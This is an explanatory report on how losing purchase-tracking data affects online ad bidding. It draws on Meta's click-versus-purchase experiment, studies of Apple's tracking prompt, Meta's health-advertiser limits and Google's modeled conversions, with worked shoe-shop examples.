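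The researchers also checked who was still buying six months later. They could look at only one week of purchases, but the original random assignment allowed a fair comparison. Ads optimized for purchases produced more of these lasting customers per dollar, so they were not just finding impulse buyers. Some of the later sales may have come from habit or from follow-up ads aimed at people who had visited the shop. The size of the long-term effect is also uncertain. The estimated cost increase was 34% in the 2022 draft, 16% in the 2023 presentation and 37% in the final analysis.

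The main result changed less, from 37% in the draft to 35% in the presentation and 31% in the published paper. The median loss is 6.2 customers per $1,000 in all three versions, but the estimate of how well the ads worked before the switch rose from 22.8 customers per $1,000 to 23.8 and then 26.2, so the same loss became a smaller share. The researchers don't explain the revision. They did change how they chose the fitted curve and began to discard the most extreme estimates, but they report that neither choice makes much difference to the median.

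### Why clicks are a poor substitute, but a usable one

The researchers chose clicks because a click is the last step toward a purchase that Meta can see on its own apps. A click-optimized bidder bids according to how likely people are to click, regardless of how likely they are to buy afterwards. Suppose most of the shoe shop's potential audience has no interest in shoes, some people enjoy looking at them, and some need a new pair.

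| Group | Share of audience | Click on the ad | Buy after clicking | Buyers per 10,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterested | 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Browsers | 10% | 4% | 1% | 4 |
| Shoppers | 10% | 2% | 3% | 6 |

If every view costs the same, a bidder that optimizes for purchases targets the shoppers and gets six buyers per 10,000 views. One that optimizes for clicks targets the browsers and gets four. The browsers are the wrong group, but the bidder still gets about three times the 1.3 buyers that showing the ad at random would bring, because it avoids the uninterested majority.

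In the real experiment, optimizing for clicks produced about three-quarters as many incremental customers per dollar as optimizing for purchases (a ratio of 20 to 26.2). The lower price of reaching people may have helped. For the same budget, the median click-optimized slice reached about 8,400 people and had five buyers, while the median purchase-optimized slice reached 6,900 and had seven. People who click but seldom buy are presumably cheaper to reach because fewer advertisers want them. Clicks also give the model many more positive examples.

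Purchases are also an imperfect goal, since some buyers would have bought without seeing an ad. Wernerfelt and colleagues suspect this is why around 10% of campaigns would have gained more customers by optimizing for clicks, which may show the ads to more people who had not already decided to buy.

### How far the 31% applies

The experiment did not measure the effect of Apple's prompt, because it removed every purchase label from the slice it changed, while Apple's change still let Meta see purchases by people who agreed to tracking and purchases made on other devices. The comparison group was also already missing some labels, because the experiment ran after the prompt was introduced. The data excluded purchases by people who had refused tracking and purchases in physical shops, so the true cost per customer was probably lower in both slices. If both slices were missing the same share of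 sales, the percentage increase in cost per customer would be unaffected.

In the experiment, the click model could still use information derived from purchases, which a ban on collecting offsite data would eventually also remove. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a lower bound on the cost of losing all pixel data.

They also tested the effect of one advertiser switching while its rivals did not. If every advertiser lost its purchase data, none could identify likely buyers as easily, and the price of reaching those buyers might fall. Some advertisers might leave, and platforms would look for other ways to find customers. Studies of advertisers after Apple's change, such as *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising*, capture more of these reactions, but they don't randomly assign which advertisers lose the data.

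Meta could not easily insert its normal click-optimization model into live purchase campaigns, so the researchers used a model with simpler inputs. In a separate test, the simpler model's cost per purchase was 10% higher than the normal model's. Dividing the $49.93 by 1.1 would reduce the increase from 31% to 19%. This adjustment is crude because the 10% refers to all purchases, not just incremental ones. The researchers report that rescaling the costs in their full analysis gave a similar main result. Still, using the weaker model probably makes optimizing for clicks look somewhat worse than it is.

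Two of the four researchers, Wernerfelt and Moakler, worked for Meta at the time, and Moakler owns Meta stock. The company benefits from evidence that tracking helps advertisers. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block publication over its findings. Nobody outside the company could have run an experiment like this, and outsiders can't easily repeat it.

Meta has kept trying to recover missing purchases. *Meta Pixel will count more conversions from Nov 12* (Rijo, 2026) describes a change that uses the shopper's device to match purchases to ads. The change is on by default for advertisers whose pixels already send data. Meta has not said whether its bidding will learn from the recovered sales.

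### Health advertisers lose the purchase goal

In January 2025, Meta began to make some advertisers give up purchase optimization outside of an experiment. The new limits apply to businesses that it classes as health and wellness. According to *Meta's New Advertising Rules* (2025), by the US law firm Foley Hoag, this covers any business "associated with medical conditions, specific health statuses, or provider/patient relationships." Meta can learn something about a buyer's health from the purchase of a hair-loss treatment, for example. The firm links the change to lawsuits over the pixel, new state privacy laws and 2023 settlements between the US Federal Trade Commission and two health companies, BetterHelp and GoodRx, over sharing users' data with social media platforms.

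Search Engine Land's *How to prevent Meta Ads restrictions on health and wellness campaigns* describes three levels of limits, based on Meta's help pages. The mildest, Core Setup, stops an advertiser from sending Meta custom details and parts of web addresses that might reveal a condition. At the middle level, the advertiser can no longer optimize for purchases or items added to a shopping cart, but can still choose an earlier event, such as a visit to the page the ad links to. Under full restrictions, the advertiser can't use any data from its website to optimize campaigns in the affected regions.

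The middle level closely resembles the switch that Meta tested in 2021, but the 31% may not apply here. A page visit is a slightly better sign of interest than a click, because the person has waited for the page to load. But Meta also stops receiving the purchase records that its models could still use as inputs during the experiment. The limits also apply to many competing health advertisers at once.

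Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the limits hurt advertisers. Before the limits took effect, ad buyers interviewed for Digiday's *As health and wellness brands brace for ad restrictions on Meta* predicted worse results and lower spending on the platform. One affected company, the shoe-insole brand Fulton, did not know why Meta had flagged it or how to fix the problem.

A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret because advertisers can get around the limits. Search Engine Land's guide suggests replacing standard events with custom ones under coded names, so that Meta can't tell a purchase from a page view. An advertiser that does this can still train the bidder on purchases, but may be sending Meta the health data Meta wants to keep out. Enforcement also appears patchy. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of how websites set up Meta's pixel, found Core Setup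 on only 34.3% of health websites, and some of those sites had other pixels running without it.

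## Advertisers on Meta after Apple's change

Meta's experiment removed purchase labels from a small part of each campaign and left the rest of the market unchanged. Apple's prompt affected the whole market at once, so Meta changed its models, advertisers moved their budgets, and ad prices shifted. In *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what online shops lost after these reactions.

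The researchers used two sets of records. Grips Intelligence, a market research company, supplied sales figures for 1,801 shop websites, broken down by day, type of device and where the visitor had come from. A data company they don't name supplied weekly spending, views, clicks and recorded conversions for 2,442 advertisers on Meta, Google and TikTok. Most of these advertisers were small brands that sell directly to consumers. For 222 of the advertisers, the researchers could also see actual sales, recorded by the shop software Shopify.

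Those numbers come from the June 2024 draft. The final version, in *Management Science*, covers 1,221 advertisers and 773 retailers, according to University of Hamburg Business School's *Apple's ATT leads to significant revenue losses for SMEs* (2025). One of the five researchers, Maximilian Kaiser, is also director of data science at Grips.

### Fewer clicks on purchase ads

In Meta's own reports, the average cost of a recorded conversion jumped by 25% about six weeks after the prompt arrived, when Apple began urging people to install the new software, and ended up about 50% higher. But this figure rises just as much when Meta can't link a sale to an ad as when the sale never happens.

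The researchers therefore looked at clicks, which Meta counts on its own apps whether or not a person has agreed to tracking. They compared two kinds of campaign run by the same advertisers, one optimized for purchases and the other mainly for link clicks. Only the purchase campaigns needed labels from outside Meta. The outcome was the click-through rate, the share of ad views that lead to a click:

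effect = change for purchase campaigns − change for click campaigns

The result was −0.52 percentage points, a 37% relative fall from the baseline click-through rate of 1.4%. The two kinds of campaign had followed similar trends before April 2021, which makes it more believable that they would have continued to without the prompt.

However, the click rate on purchase ads fell only 7.7% from before to after the change, not 37%, according to Aridor and Che's first draft, *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising*. If that figure also holds for the advertisers in the comparison, purchase campaigns lost only about 0.11 points, and the other 0.41 came from improvement in click campaigns. The method counts this improvement as part of the damage, on the assumption that whatever helped click campaigns, such as a better prediction model, would have helped purchase campaigns too if their labels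 had kept coming. That may be right. But Meta may also have worked harder on click campaigns because purchase labels had become scarce, in which case the 37% would be too high.

Clicks are also an indirect sign of how well a purchase bidder is working. In the earlier shoe shop example, a bidder that finds the shoppers gets a click-through rate of 2% and six buyers per 10,000 views. If it loses labels and begins to show half its ads to uninterested people, its click-through rate falls to 1.1% and it gets about three buyers. If it shifts toward the browsers instead, its click-through rate doubles to 4%, but the number of buyers still falls, to four. A drop in clicks therefore suggests that the ads reached people who cared less about them, but the size of the drop doesn't show how many sales were lost.

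The comparison would also be misleading if advertisers had moved their best campaigns from purchases to clicks, but Aridor and colleagues found no measurable shift in spending. Before the prompt, nearly 93% of campaigns aimed at actions outside Meta. Advertisers mostly kept using them afterwards, apparently because they thought a bidder with damaged purchase labels was still better than one with complete click labels.

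### Worse ads or missing records

Cecere and Lemaire (2024), in *Have I Seen you Before?*, used Meta's planning tool to compare how many views and actions a budget was forecast to buy on iPhones and on Android phones. From March to July 2021, they collected forecasts on both kinds of phone for 1,032 audiences in the United States, such as young men interested in games. They compared the forecasts at a budget of €100 a day.

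After Apple introduced the prompt, the forecast number of actions per view fell by 7.5% on iPhones relative to Android. Nearly all of the fall came from ads optimized for app installs, for which the number fell by about 21%, while it rose by about 1% for ads optimized for link clicks. Prices were rising on both platforms, but the price of reaching iPhone users fell by 10% relative to Android. These averages understate the eventual effect because only about 13% of iPhone users had the new software when the "after" period began. With a later starting date, when about 70% had it, actions fell by 10.5% and the price by 14%, both relative to Android.

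A worse optimizer would produce this contrast between installs and clicks, because finding people who will install an app takes more outside data than finding people who will tap an ad. Missing records would also produce it, because when users refuse tracking, Meta can still see their clicks but not their installs.

Cecere and Lemaire tried to separate the two by comparing audiences of different sizes. They argue that Meta's ability to observe a conversion shouldn't depend on audience size. Yet the fall was 0.02 percentage points for the smallest fifth of audiences and about 0.10 for the largest, so they conclude that at least part of it was real. Measuring the fall in percentage points weakens this test. If large audiences had higher action rates to begin with, hiding the same fraction of installs everywhere would lower their rates by more points.

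The difference may not matter much for the bids. Cecere and Lemaire think the forecasts likely come from models trained on Meta's full record of ad results. If the bidder learns from the same record, missing installs lower its bids for iPhone users, just as unseen sales did for phone A in the earlier example. Some of the 10% drop in relative prices may have come from these lower bids, and some from advertisers moving money to Android.

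### How much revenue the shops lost

Aridor and colleagues avoided the problem of missing conversions by measuring total sales, which a shop records whether or not anyone can link them to an ad. But Apple released the prompt to everyone at about the same time, so they had no unaffected shops to use as a comparison. Instead, they split the shops at the median by the share of revenue that came from Facebook and Instagram visitors in the year before the prompt, and compared the two halves from 12 months before the change to 18 months after it.

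The published version of *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* estimates that revenue at more exposed firms fell by 8% to 40% relative to less exposed firms, depending on the method. Earlier versions gave a single figure. The June 2024 draft reported 39.4%, although the estimate in its main table works out to 37.1%, and a later abstract by Aridor and colleagues gives 37%. The range better reflects what the data can support.

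These figures are all relative to other shops. UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet* describes the result as slower growth. That fits the draft's charts, in which sales at exposed shops flattened while sales at the others kept growing. Suppose two shops each sell $100,000 a month before the prompt. If the less exposed shop grows to $150,000 and the more exposed one falls to $94,000, the relative loss is 37%, though the more exposed shop's own sales fell only 6%.

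The draft's estimates differ a good deal by method and group. The percentages below follow from its regression results.

| Comparison | Relative change in revenue |
|---|---|
| More against less revenue from Meta visitors | −37% |
| The same, within product categories | −33% |
| More against less revenue from users of Apple's mobile devices | −41% |
| The same, within product categories | −30% |
| Meta comparison, smaller firms only | −68% |
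| Meta comparison, larger firms only | +17% (could be chance) |
| Shopify shops, by share of ad spending on Meta | −21% (weak evidence) |
| The same, allowing for changes in ad spending | −14% (could be chance) |

Firms that depend on Meta may differ from others in ways that affected their sales after April 2021. To address this, the researchers show that the two groups had similar revenue trends before the prompt, compare firms within the same product category, and repeat the analysis using dependence on Apple users to measure exposure. The last check is useful because 42% of firms were exposed under only one of the two measures. The gap also opened gradually, as more people installed the new software.

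These checks can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed in 2021. The year before the prompt was the first full year of the pandemic, when many people shopped online because they had little choice. Small brands that had grown quickly through Instagram may have been hurt most when people went back to physical shops. Similar trends during the boom would not reveal that difference.

The size of the loss is also hard to reconcile with how little the websites seemed to rely on Meta. In the draft, the median site got about 1% of its revenue from Facebook and Instagram visitors, and the average was 4%. That puts the average for the exposed half at roughly 7 or 8%, so losing all of this revenue would have cut their sales by that much. The figures come from Google Analytics, which credits each sale to the buyer's last visit, so Instagram gets no credit when someone discovers a shop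 there and returns later through a search. Meta's true contribution was probably larger, but it would have to be about five times the measured share for even the loss of every Meta customer to produce a 37% drop.

UCLA Anderson Review gives much higher figures for the final version, with about 60% of small firms' traffic and 30% of large firms' coming from Meta. These figures presumably cover something narrower than all visits, such as visits from ads. Small firms' greater reliance on Meta suggests why they suffered more. The statistical method may also have contributed to that result, because it uses logarithms and weights every site equally, so a few small sites whose sales nearly vanished could shift the average substantially.

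The Shopify records can be tied more directly to advertising because they separate new customers from returning ones. At shops that had spent heavily on Meta, orders from new customers fell by 29% relative to other shops. The fall in repeat orders was smaller and could have been due to chance. We would expect this pattern if ads had become worse at finding new buyers. Adjusting for changes in advertising budgets reduced the fall in new-customer orders to 23%, so part of it came from shops buying fewer ads.

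According to the University of Hamburg Business School, France's competition authority used the findings in its case against Apple to reject the company's argument that the prompt had not hurt advertisers.

### Moving money to Google

Shops could try to make up for weaker ads on Meta by advertising elsewhere. Among the advertisers that had relied most on Meta, Google's share of spending rose by 4.8 percentage points compared with other advertisers, while Meta's fell by 4.4 and TikTok's did not rise. Google was less exposed to Apple's change, partly because a search for running shoes shows what a person wants without any tracking.

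This reallocation makes the revenue comparison harder to interpret. *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* reports that prices for Google's search ads rose after the prompt. If former Meta advertisers contributed to that rise, Apple's change also raised ad prices for shops that had always used Google, and the revenue gap between the two groups understates the damage. But some customers whom the exposed shops failed to reach may have bought from less exposed rivals, which would widen the gap without reducing total sales.

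### Why the experiment may overstate the harm

Meta's experiment removed every purchase label from the slice that switched to clicks, whereas Apple's prompt removed only some. After the prompt, Meta could also fill gaps with estimates and retrain its models to make better use of what remained. Aridor and colleagues therefore expect the experiment to overstate the prompt's effect, by an amount that depends on how well Meta adapted. This is compatible with Wernerfelt and colleagues' lower bound, because that bound was for losing all pixel data.

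If this argument is right, it casts doubt on the largest revenue estimates. In the experiment, switching to clicks cut the number of incremental customers per dollar by about 24%. A shop that found all its customers through Meta and kept its budget the same would lose about 24% of its new customers. Apple's change should have done less harm than that, and most shops also found customers elsewhere. Some shops added to their losses by cutting their budgets, and shops also lost the repeat purchases that the missing customers might have made. Even so, worse targeting alone could more easily explain a loss near the bottom of the 8–40% range than one near the top.

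### When the remaining people are easier to predict

The people who refuse tracking may already have been producing poor data. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz studied an online travel company after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation required consent for tracking. The company could no longer track 12.5% of consumers, but it could follow the remaining consumers for longer and predict their behavior better. Advertisers also valued these consumers more highly on average, which made up for some of the loss.

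A likely explanation is that privacy-minded people had been deleting their cookies. Someone who compares hotels on four evenings and deletes their cookies each time appears in the data as four people, three of whom never book. Once that person can refuse tracking outright, those misleading records disappear. People who keep their cookies have longer histories, and the model no longer confuses them with people who delete theirs.

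This could have reduced the effect of Apple's prompt, but probably not by much. People had little reason to clear an iPhone's advertising identifier regularly, and far more than 12.5% of them refused tracking. Better predictions for people who can still be tracked also don't correct the bids for those who refused, if the two groups buy at different rates.

### Publishers and app developers adapt

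The prices that companies receive for ad space also suggest what the lost records were worth, since advertisers bid according to what they expect to gain from each ad view. In *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier restriction. In September 2020, seven months before the tracking prompt, Apple blocked third-party cookies in every browser on the iPhone. The researchers had a random sample of 100,000 ad views a month from a company that manages ads for thousands of US websites, mostly blogs about topics like food and parenting.

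The average price of an iPhone view fell by 1.2% relative to Android. Meanwhile, the price of a view on a desktop computer rose by 3.7% relative to Safari users on Macs, most of whom advertisers already couldn't track. Advertisers who could no longer recognize wealthy iPhone owners on their phones were apparently willing to pay more to reach them on their computers. With iPhones making up 55% of views and desktops 13%, the two effects almost cancel:

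0.55 × (−1.2%) + 0.13 × 3.7% ≈ −0.2%

Both effects had faded by the middle of 2021. Google's records show that from May, websites could again sell personalized ads for nearly all iPhone views. Kircher and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to a Google system that lets a website supply its own identifier for each visitor. If they are right, prices recovered because the industry found another way to recognize people, so the recovery is weak evidence of how well bidders do without tracking.

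The −0.2% leaves out some of the damage. It comes from an average that counts every website equally, and larger sites lost more. It also covers only ad slots that sold. Networks that pay very little, and often fill slots nobody else wants, took a larger share of iPhone views after the change and kept it through the end of the data. News sites may have suffered more than food blogs, where the subject of the page already suggests what to advertise. Apple's tracking prompt also arrived shortly before prices recovered, and may have led some advertisers to move money from apps to websites.

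App developers were expected to be among the main victims of the prompt, and Facebook warned in 2020 that free apps would have to charge subscriptions or sell more in-app purchases. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) followed every app in Apple's and Google's stores for 18 months around the change. Releases of new apps on Apple's store fell by about 16% relative to Google's over the whole period, but most of the drop came right after the prompt and faded within weeks. Withdrawals rose by about 7%. Apps used about 9% fewer ready-made software packages for showing ads and about 2% more for taking payments.

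The researchers describe the typical effect as below 0.3 standard deviations, their threshold for an effect large enough to matter. The fall in new releases was 0.38, above that threshold, so for releases they rely on how quickly the numbers recovered. PPC Land describes a longer analysis of 2.2 million apps that also shows no visible jump in April 2021 in the share of paid apps or of apps with in-app payments.

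Advertisers could have suffered large losses even though the number of apps stayed stable. Cheyre and colleagues had no data on advertisers, ad revenue or developers' profits, and they point out that keeping an app in the store costs little. Their results contradict the prediction that free apps would disappear, but don't show whether the ads in those apps still reached the right people.

### Meta's losses and recovery

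In February 2022, Meta, which had campaigned against the prompt, told investors that it expected the prompt to cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue that year, according to the marketing software company Cometly. This forecast is easy to confuse with an estimate reported in AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency has hit social media for $10 billion*. Lotame, an advertising technology firm, estimated that Facebook, Twitter, Snap and YouTube together lost almost $10 billion in the second half of 2021. Lotame later predicted that the four platforms would lose $16 billion in 2022, according to eMarketer's *Meta calls out AppTrackingTransparency as anti-competitive*.

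None of these figures isolates Apple's effect from everything else that was hurting ad sales. Pixel Envy's *Ad Tech Revenue Statements Indicate Unclear Effects of App Tracking Transparency* quotes the industry analyst Eric Seufert, who called separating the causes "impractical, if not impossible" but still considered the prompt a key factor.

Meta's advertising business later recovered. In December 2025, Seufert credited four changes Meta had made, but in Mobile Dev Memo's *Does Apple police fingerprinting?* he also discussed a rival explanation. Fingerprinting means recognizing a device from a combination of features such as its model, language and network address. Apple's rules forbid it, but if Apple failed to enforce them, ad companies could have kept linking sales to ads for people who had refused tracking. Meta's results would then reflect how well its bidding works with partly restored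 labels.

In 2026, Meta claimed that GEM, a large model it uses to recommend ads, had raised conversions by 18.9%. To check this figure, an outsider would need to know which people saw ads chosen with GEM's help, what a comparable group bought without it, and how many of the conversions Meta had observed rather than estimated. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the damage from 2021 Meta had repaired, because a better model might have raised conversions just as much if Apple had never introduced the prompt.

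## Modeled conversions: when a model estimates the missing sales

Since April 2021, the sales figures in Google's advertising reports have included estimates for people who refused cookies. Google can't see which of these people clicked on an ad before buying, so a statistical model attributes purchases to ads using data from people whose clicks and purchases Google can link. These estimates, called modeled conversions, also go to Google's automated bidder, so errors in them affect both how many sales advertisers think their ads produced and what they pay for later clicks.

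Leaving the missing sales uncounted would also do harm. Google's *About modeled conversions* warns that a bidder trained on incomplete data may neglect people who refused consent or who use certain browsers, because ads shown to them appear to perform badly. Phone A had this problem in the earlier example.

### Filling in the links

The method in Google's *Your guide to conversion modeling* has four steps. Google separates the ad traffic in which it can link clicks to sales from the traffic in which it can't. It divides the observable traffic into subgroups that share characteristics such as country, time of day and browser, and calculates a conversion rate for each. It then sorts the unobservable traffic into the same subgroups. Finally, a model uses the known rates to link the remaining clicks with the remaining sales. In simplified form,

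modeled conversions = sum over subgroups of (unobservable clicks × observed conversion rate)

Suppose 3% of observable morning clicks in France lead to a sale, as do 5% of observable evening clicks. If Google can't follow another 1,000 morning clicks and 500 evening clicks, the model estimates 30 sales from the morning clicks and 25 from the evening clicks. In practice, Google also draws on surveys and panels of users, and builds separate models for different kinds of ad and for different causes of missing links.

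Google models missing sales when people refuse cookies, when a browser blocks cookies, when Apple's tracking rules apply, and when someone clicks on an ad on a phone but buys on a laptop. For purchases on another device, it extrapolates from people who are signed in to Google's services. It also estimates the value of each modeled sale from the value of the sales it observed.

All of this depends on an assumption that people whose purchases Google can't link to ads behave like the observable people in the same subgroup:

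P(sale | x, unobserved) = P(sale | x, observed)

Here x stands for the characteristics that define the subgroup. Statisticians call data that meet this condition "missing at random". The assumption is easier to believe when a browser blocks tracking than when people refuse consent. A browser that blocks third-party cookies blocks them for everyone who uses it, and those people may not differ much from users of another browser in the same country. People who refuse consent choose not to be tracked, and whatever made them refuse may also affect how they shop.

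### What a website sends after a refusal

Google learns about refusals through consent mode, a feature that passes on a visitor's choice in a website's cookie banner. According to Google's *About consent mode*, a website can install a basic or an advanced version. In the basic version, Google's code doesn't load unless the visitor consents, so Google receives no data about a refusal. In the advanced version, the code loads immediately, and after a refusal it sends Google short messages called cookieless pings.

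A ping can include a record that a purchase happened, the time, the browser type, the visitor's consent choice, and whether the current page or an earlier one in the visit had an ad-click code in its address. It contains no cookie to connect the purchase to something the same person did last week.

The pings let Google adjust its model to the particular advertiser. With the basic version, Google has to use a general model.

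To get modeled conversions through Google's consent mode, an advertiser also needs at least 700 ad clicks over seven days for each combination of country and website domain. Google says it leaves out modeled conversions when it has too little data to be confident in them.

### 4,000 clicks without consent

Suppose the shoe shop's ads get 10,000 clicks, 6,000 of them from people who accept cookies. Those 6,000 clicks lead to 240 sales, a rate of 4%. If the model applies the same rate to the other 4,000 clicks, it estimates 160 more sales, for a total of 400. But if people who refuse cookies buy only half as often, their clicks led to 80 sales, and the true total is 320.

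With a target of $40 per sale, the bidder offers $1.60 a click ($40 × 4%) when the right bid is $1.28 ($40 × 3.2%), so it overvalues the traffic by 25%. In a first-price auction, the 10,000 clicks cost $16,000. The shop can't see the error in its report because $16,000 divided by 400 reported sales is $40, although each real sale cost $50. If the bidder bids separately on the two groups, it pays the target $40 per sale for people who consented and $80 per sale for everyone else.

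Google does not simply copy the 4%. Google's *About consent mode modeling* reports that people who consent are typically two to five times more likely to convert than people who don't. One likely reason is that someone who leaves a website within seconds never gets around to accepting its cookies. Google therefore estimates how the two groups differ, and scales the observed rate:

modeled conversions = unobservable clicks × observed conversion rate × k

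If consenting people are twice as likely to buy, k should be 0.5, and if they are five times as likely, 0.2. The table shows how the shop's total changes when the model uses the wrong value.

| k in the model | True k | Modeled sales | Actual sales without consent | Error in total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 160 | 80 | +25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 80 | 80 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80 | 32 | +18% |
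| 0.2 | 0.5 | 32 | 80 | −15% |

The error also grows as consent falls. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 clicks came with consent, using a k of 1 instead of 0.5 would overstate total sales by 67%.

In an example from Google, half of users consent and the advertiser loses track of 12 of its 62 conversions. Modeling adds nine conversions to the 50 observed, an 18% increase, so the advertiser sees 59, three fewer than really happened. The shortfall is deliberate, since Google says it tries to minimize over-prediction and accepts that some real conversions will go uncounted.

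Google doesn't publish its formula for k. The pings would let Google compare how often the two groups buy per visit to the site, but only across all visitors, including regular customers who typed in the address. A bidder needs the ratio among people who clicked on an ad. If people who refuse cookies buy half as often as others overall but a quarter as often after clicking on an ad, a k based on all visitors would be twice as high as it should be.

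### The right total in the wrong campaign

Knowing the shop's total sales limits how far off the estimate can be. In the advanced version of consent mode, Google receives a ping for a purchase even if the buyer refused cookies. Suppose these pings show 100 purchases by people who refused. The model links existing purchases to clicks, so it can't credit 160 of them to ads. Even if it credits all 100, the total credited to ads is 340, which is 6% too high instead of 25%.

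In this case, 20 of the 100 buyers had not clicked on an ad. They might have come from a newsletter or a friend's recommendation. The ad-click code in a ping might help identify some purchases made in the same visit as the click, but Google says it can't observe whether a conversion followed an ad if the user hasn't consented.

A limit on total sales also doesn't show which campaign produced them. Suppose the shop runs one campaign on news sites and another on recipe sites. Each gets 3,000 clicks with consent, leading to 120 sales, and 2,000 without. The model correctly estimates that the clicks without consent led to 80 sales across both campaigns. Because the two campaigns perform equally well among people who consented, it attributes 40 of those sales to each.

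| | News sites | Recipe sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sales with consent | 120 | 120 |
| Modeled sales without consent | 40 | 40 |
| Actual sales without consent | 70 | 10 |
| Bid per click based on the model | $1.28 | $1.28 |
| Right bid per click | $1.52 | $1.04 |

The bidder offers 16% too little for clicks on news sites and 23% too much for clicks on recipe sites. The total in Google's report exactly matches the shop's till, so the owner would not find these errors by comparing the two. If the shop uses the report to divide its budget, it will also treat the two campaigns as equally good.

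### Testing the model on hidden sales

Google checks its models by hiding some of the conversions it observed, estimating them as if they were missing, and comparing the estimates with the real numbers. It calls this holdback validation, which is different from the holdouts in advertising experiments. The check can show that a model is out of date or uses badly chosen subgroups.

However, every hidden conversion comes from someone whose purchases Google can observe. Suppose Google hides the 60 sales that came from 1,500 of the shop's consenting clicks. A model with a rate of 4% estimates 1,500 × 0.04 = 60 sales, which matches the hidden total exactly. But the same model estimates twice as many sales as people who refused cookies actually made. Hiding more sales would make the test more precise, but the test still would not include anyone who refused.

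O'Brien and colleagues' simulation at Twitter has the same limitation, because it hid the sales of users who were no different from the rest. Surveys and panels could reveal some of the difference between the groups, but people who join a panel have agreed to be observed. Google acknowledges that the share of conversions it can recover depends on how well the people it observes represent all of an advertiser's customers.

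Google's published recovery figures don't show how accurate its modeling is. When Google introduced modeling for consent mode, *Conversion modeling through Consent Mode in Google Ads* (de Freitas, 2021) reported early results in which the model recovered more than 70% of the click-to-sale links lost to refusals. A later Google help page puts the figure at "more than half." Google can't observe the lost links, so it must have estimated how many there were. A recovery rate also counts every link the model fills in, even if the model credits the wrong ad. In the example of the news and recipe sites, the recovery rate was 100% and both bids were wrong.

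Independent tests of accuracy seem to be scarce. An outsider would need to know which buyers clicked on an ad after refusing cookies, and the refusal hides this information. Randomized experiments can avoid the problem by comparing total sales between groups, but they don't show whether the model credited the right click.

Advertisers can see little of the modeling. Google puts modeled and observed conversions in the same column. Google's *About consent mode impact results* describes a separate figure, modeled conversions divided by observed ones, which measures how much modeling has added. Google displays it for only four weeks after modeling begins, and only if it is at least 1%. For the shop, it would be 160 ÷ 240, or 67%, and the shop could not tell from it that the right figure was 33%.

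### When bidding changes the evidence

The bidder's choices also affect the data behind the next estimate. Kraft and colleagues found that ad slots without Apple's advertising identifier sell for less. If clicks from people who refuse cookies are similarly cheap, and the model wrongly rates them as highly as other clicks, they will look like a bargain and the bidder will buy more of them.

Suppose the shop's next 10,000 clicks include 4,000 with consent and 6,000 without. The clicks with consent lead to 160 sales, and the model, still applying a rate of 4%, adds 240. The report again shows 400 sales, but the real number has dropped from 320 to 280 because the 6,000 clicks without consent led to only 120. The overcount has grown from 25% to 43%. If the new clicks cost less, the campaign will appear to have improved.

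In the advanced version of consent mode, the purchase pings should stop much of this drift, because they limit how many sales the model can assign. In the basic version, Google receives no pings to check the estimate against. Testing the model by hiding known sales wouldn't reveal the error either, since the 4% rate remains correct for people who consent.

The bidder may also change who is in each subgroup. If it raises its bids for evening clicks, it wins auctions it used to lose, and the people it now reaches may be less interested in shoes. Google can measure the change in conversion rate among people who consent, but if the difference between them and people who refuse also changes, the old value of k no longer applies.

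Small advertisers face the opposite problem. Suppose a shop gets 600 clicks a week, too few for modeling, but has the same consent and conversion rates as the shop above. Google can link only three-quarters of its sales to ads (240 of every 320). If the bidder counts clicks without a linked sale as failures, it bids 25% too little. The shop then wins fewer auctions, which makes it harder to reach 700 clicks.

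If the shop crosses the threshold, accurate modeling will raise its reported sales by a third, even though its actual sales haven't changed. If it had earlier raised its target cost per sale to make up for the missing records, it would now bid too much. Google tells advertisers who made such adjustments to watch their spending and gradually return to their old targets.

### Meta's estimates for iPhone users

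Meta's closest equivalent is Aggregated Event Measurement, which measures what people do on websites and in apps after seeing an ad on an iPhone with iOS 14.5 or later. It has affected reports and bidding differently.

In December 2020, Facebook (2020), now Meta, warned advertisers that some figures in their reports would rely on statistical modeling and would be labeled in the product. Other figures would omit some iPhone users' actions. The following month, Facebook (2021) announced a bidding restriction that let each website domain use no more than eight kinds of conversion to optimize campaigns. Advertisers had to choose and rank them. Meta later dropped this requirement but kept the system. *Aggregated Event Measurement is changing, and I have questions* (Jon Loomer's Pubcast) describes the change as puzzling because Apple's rules had not changed.

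*Meta Aggregated Event Measurement*, a guide by Branch, a company that measures app advertising, explains that advertisers can still use the system to count app installs and optimize campaigns, even for people who have refused tracking. Meta tells developers only that it may use statistical modeling where data are missing or partial. That is much less than Google discloses, and too little to tell what Meta assumes about people who refuse.

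### Counting sales on the customer's device

On November 12, 2026, Meta began to recover some missing sales by matching them directly. It did this through a setting called "Measure conversions on customer devices," which applied unless advertisers opted out. Rijo cites a German trade site's report that Meta planned a gradual rollout.

Digital Matters' *Meta Pixel Now Measures Conversions on the Customer's Device by Default* (2026) gives Meta's example of a person who sees an ad for a lamp on Instagram and buys the lamp from the advertiser's website two days later. Meta may have a record of both events but be unable to connect them. With the new setting, the customer's phone or computer connects them, using temporary data about the device and information such as an email address the customer gave the shop. Meta says it receives only confirmation of the purchase and the name of the campaign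 credited with it. Meta hasn't published technical details of the matching.

If the matching works as Meta describes, it doesn't depend on the assumption that unobserved customers behave like observed ones. But it covers only some of the missing sales. The feature works only on websites that require customers to log in with an email address or phone number, and it isn't active for people in the European Union or the UK. Customers with accounts are probably more loyal than people who buy once as guests, so a platform that learned from these sales would still have an unrepresentative sample.

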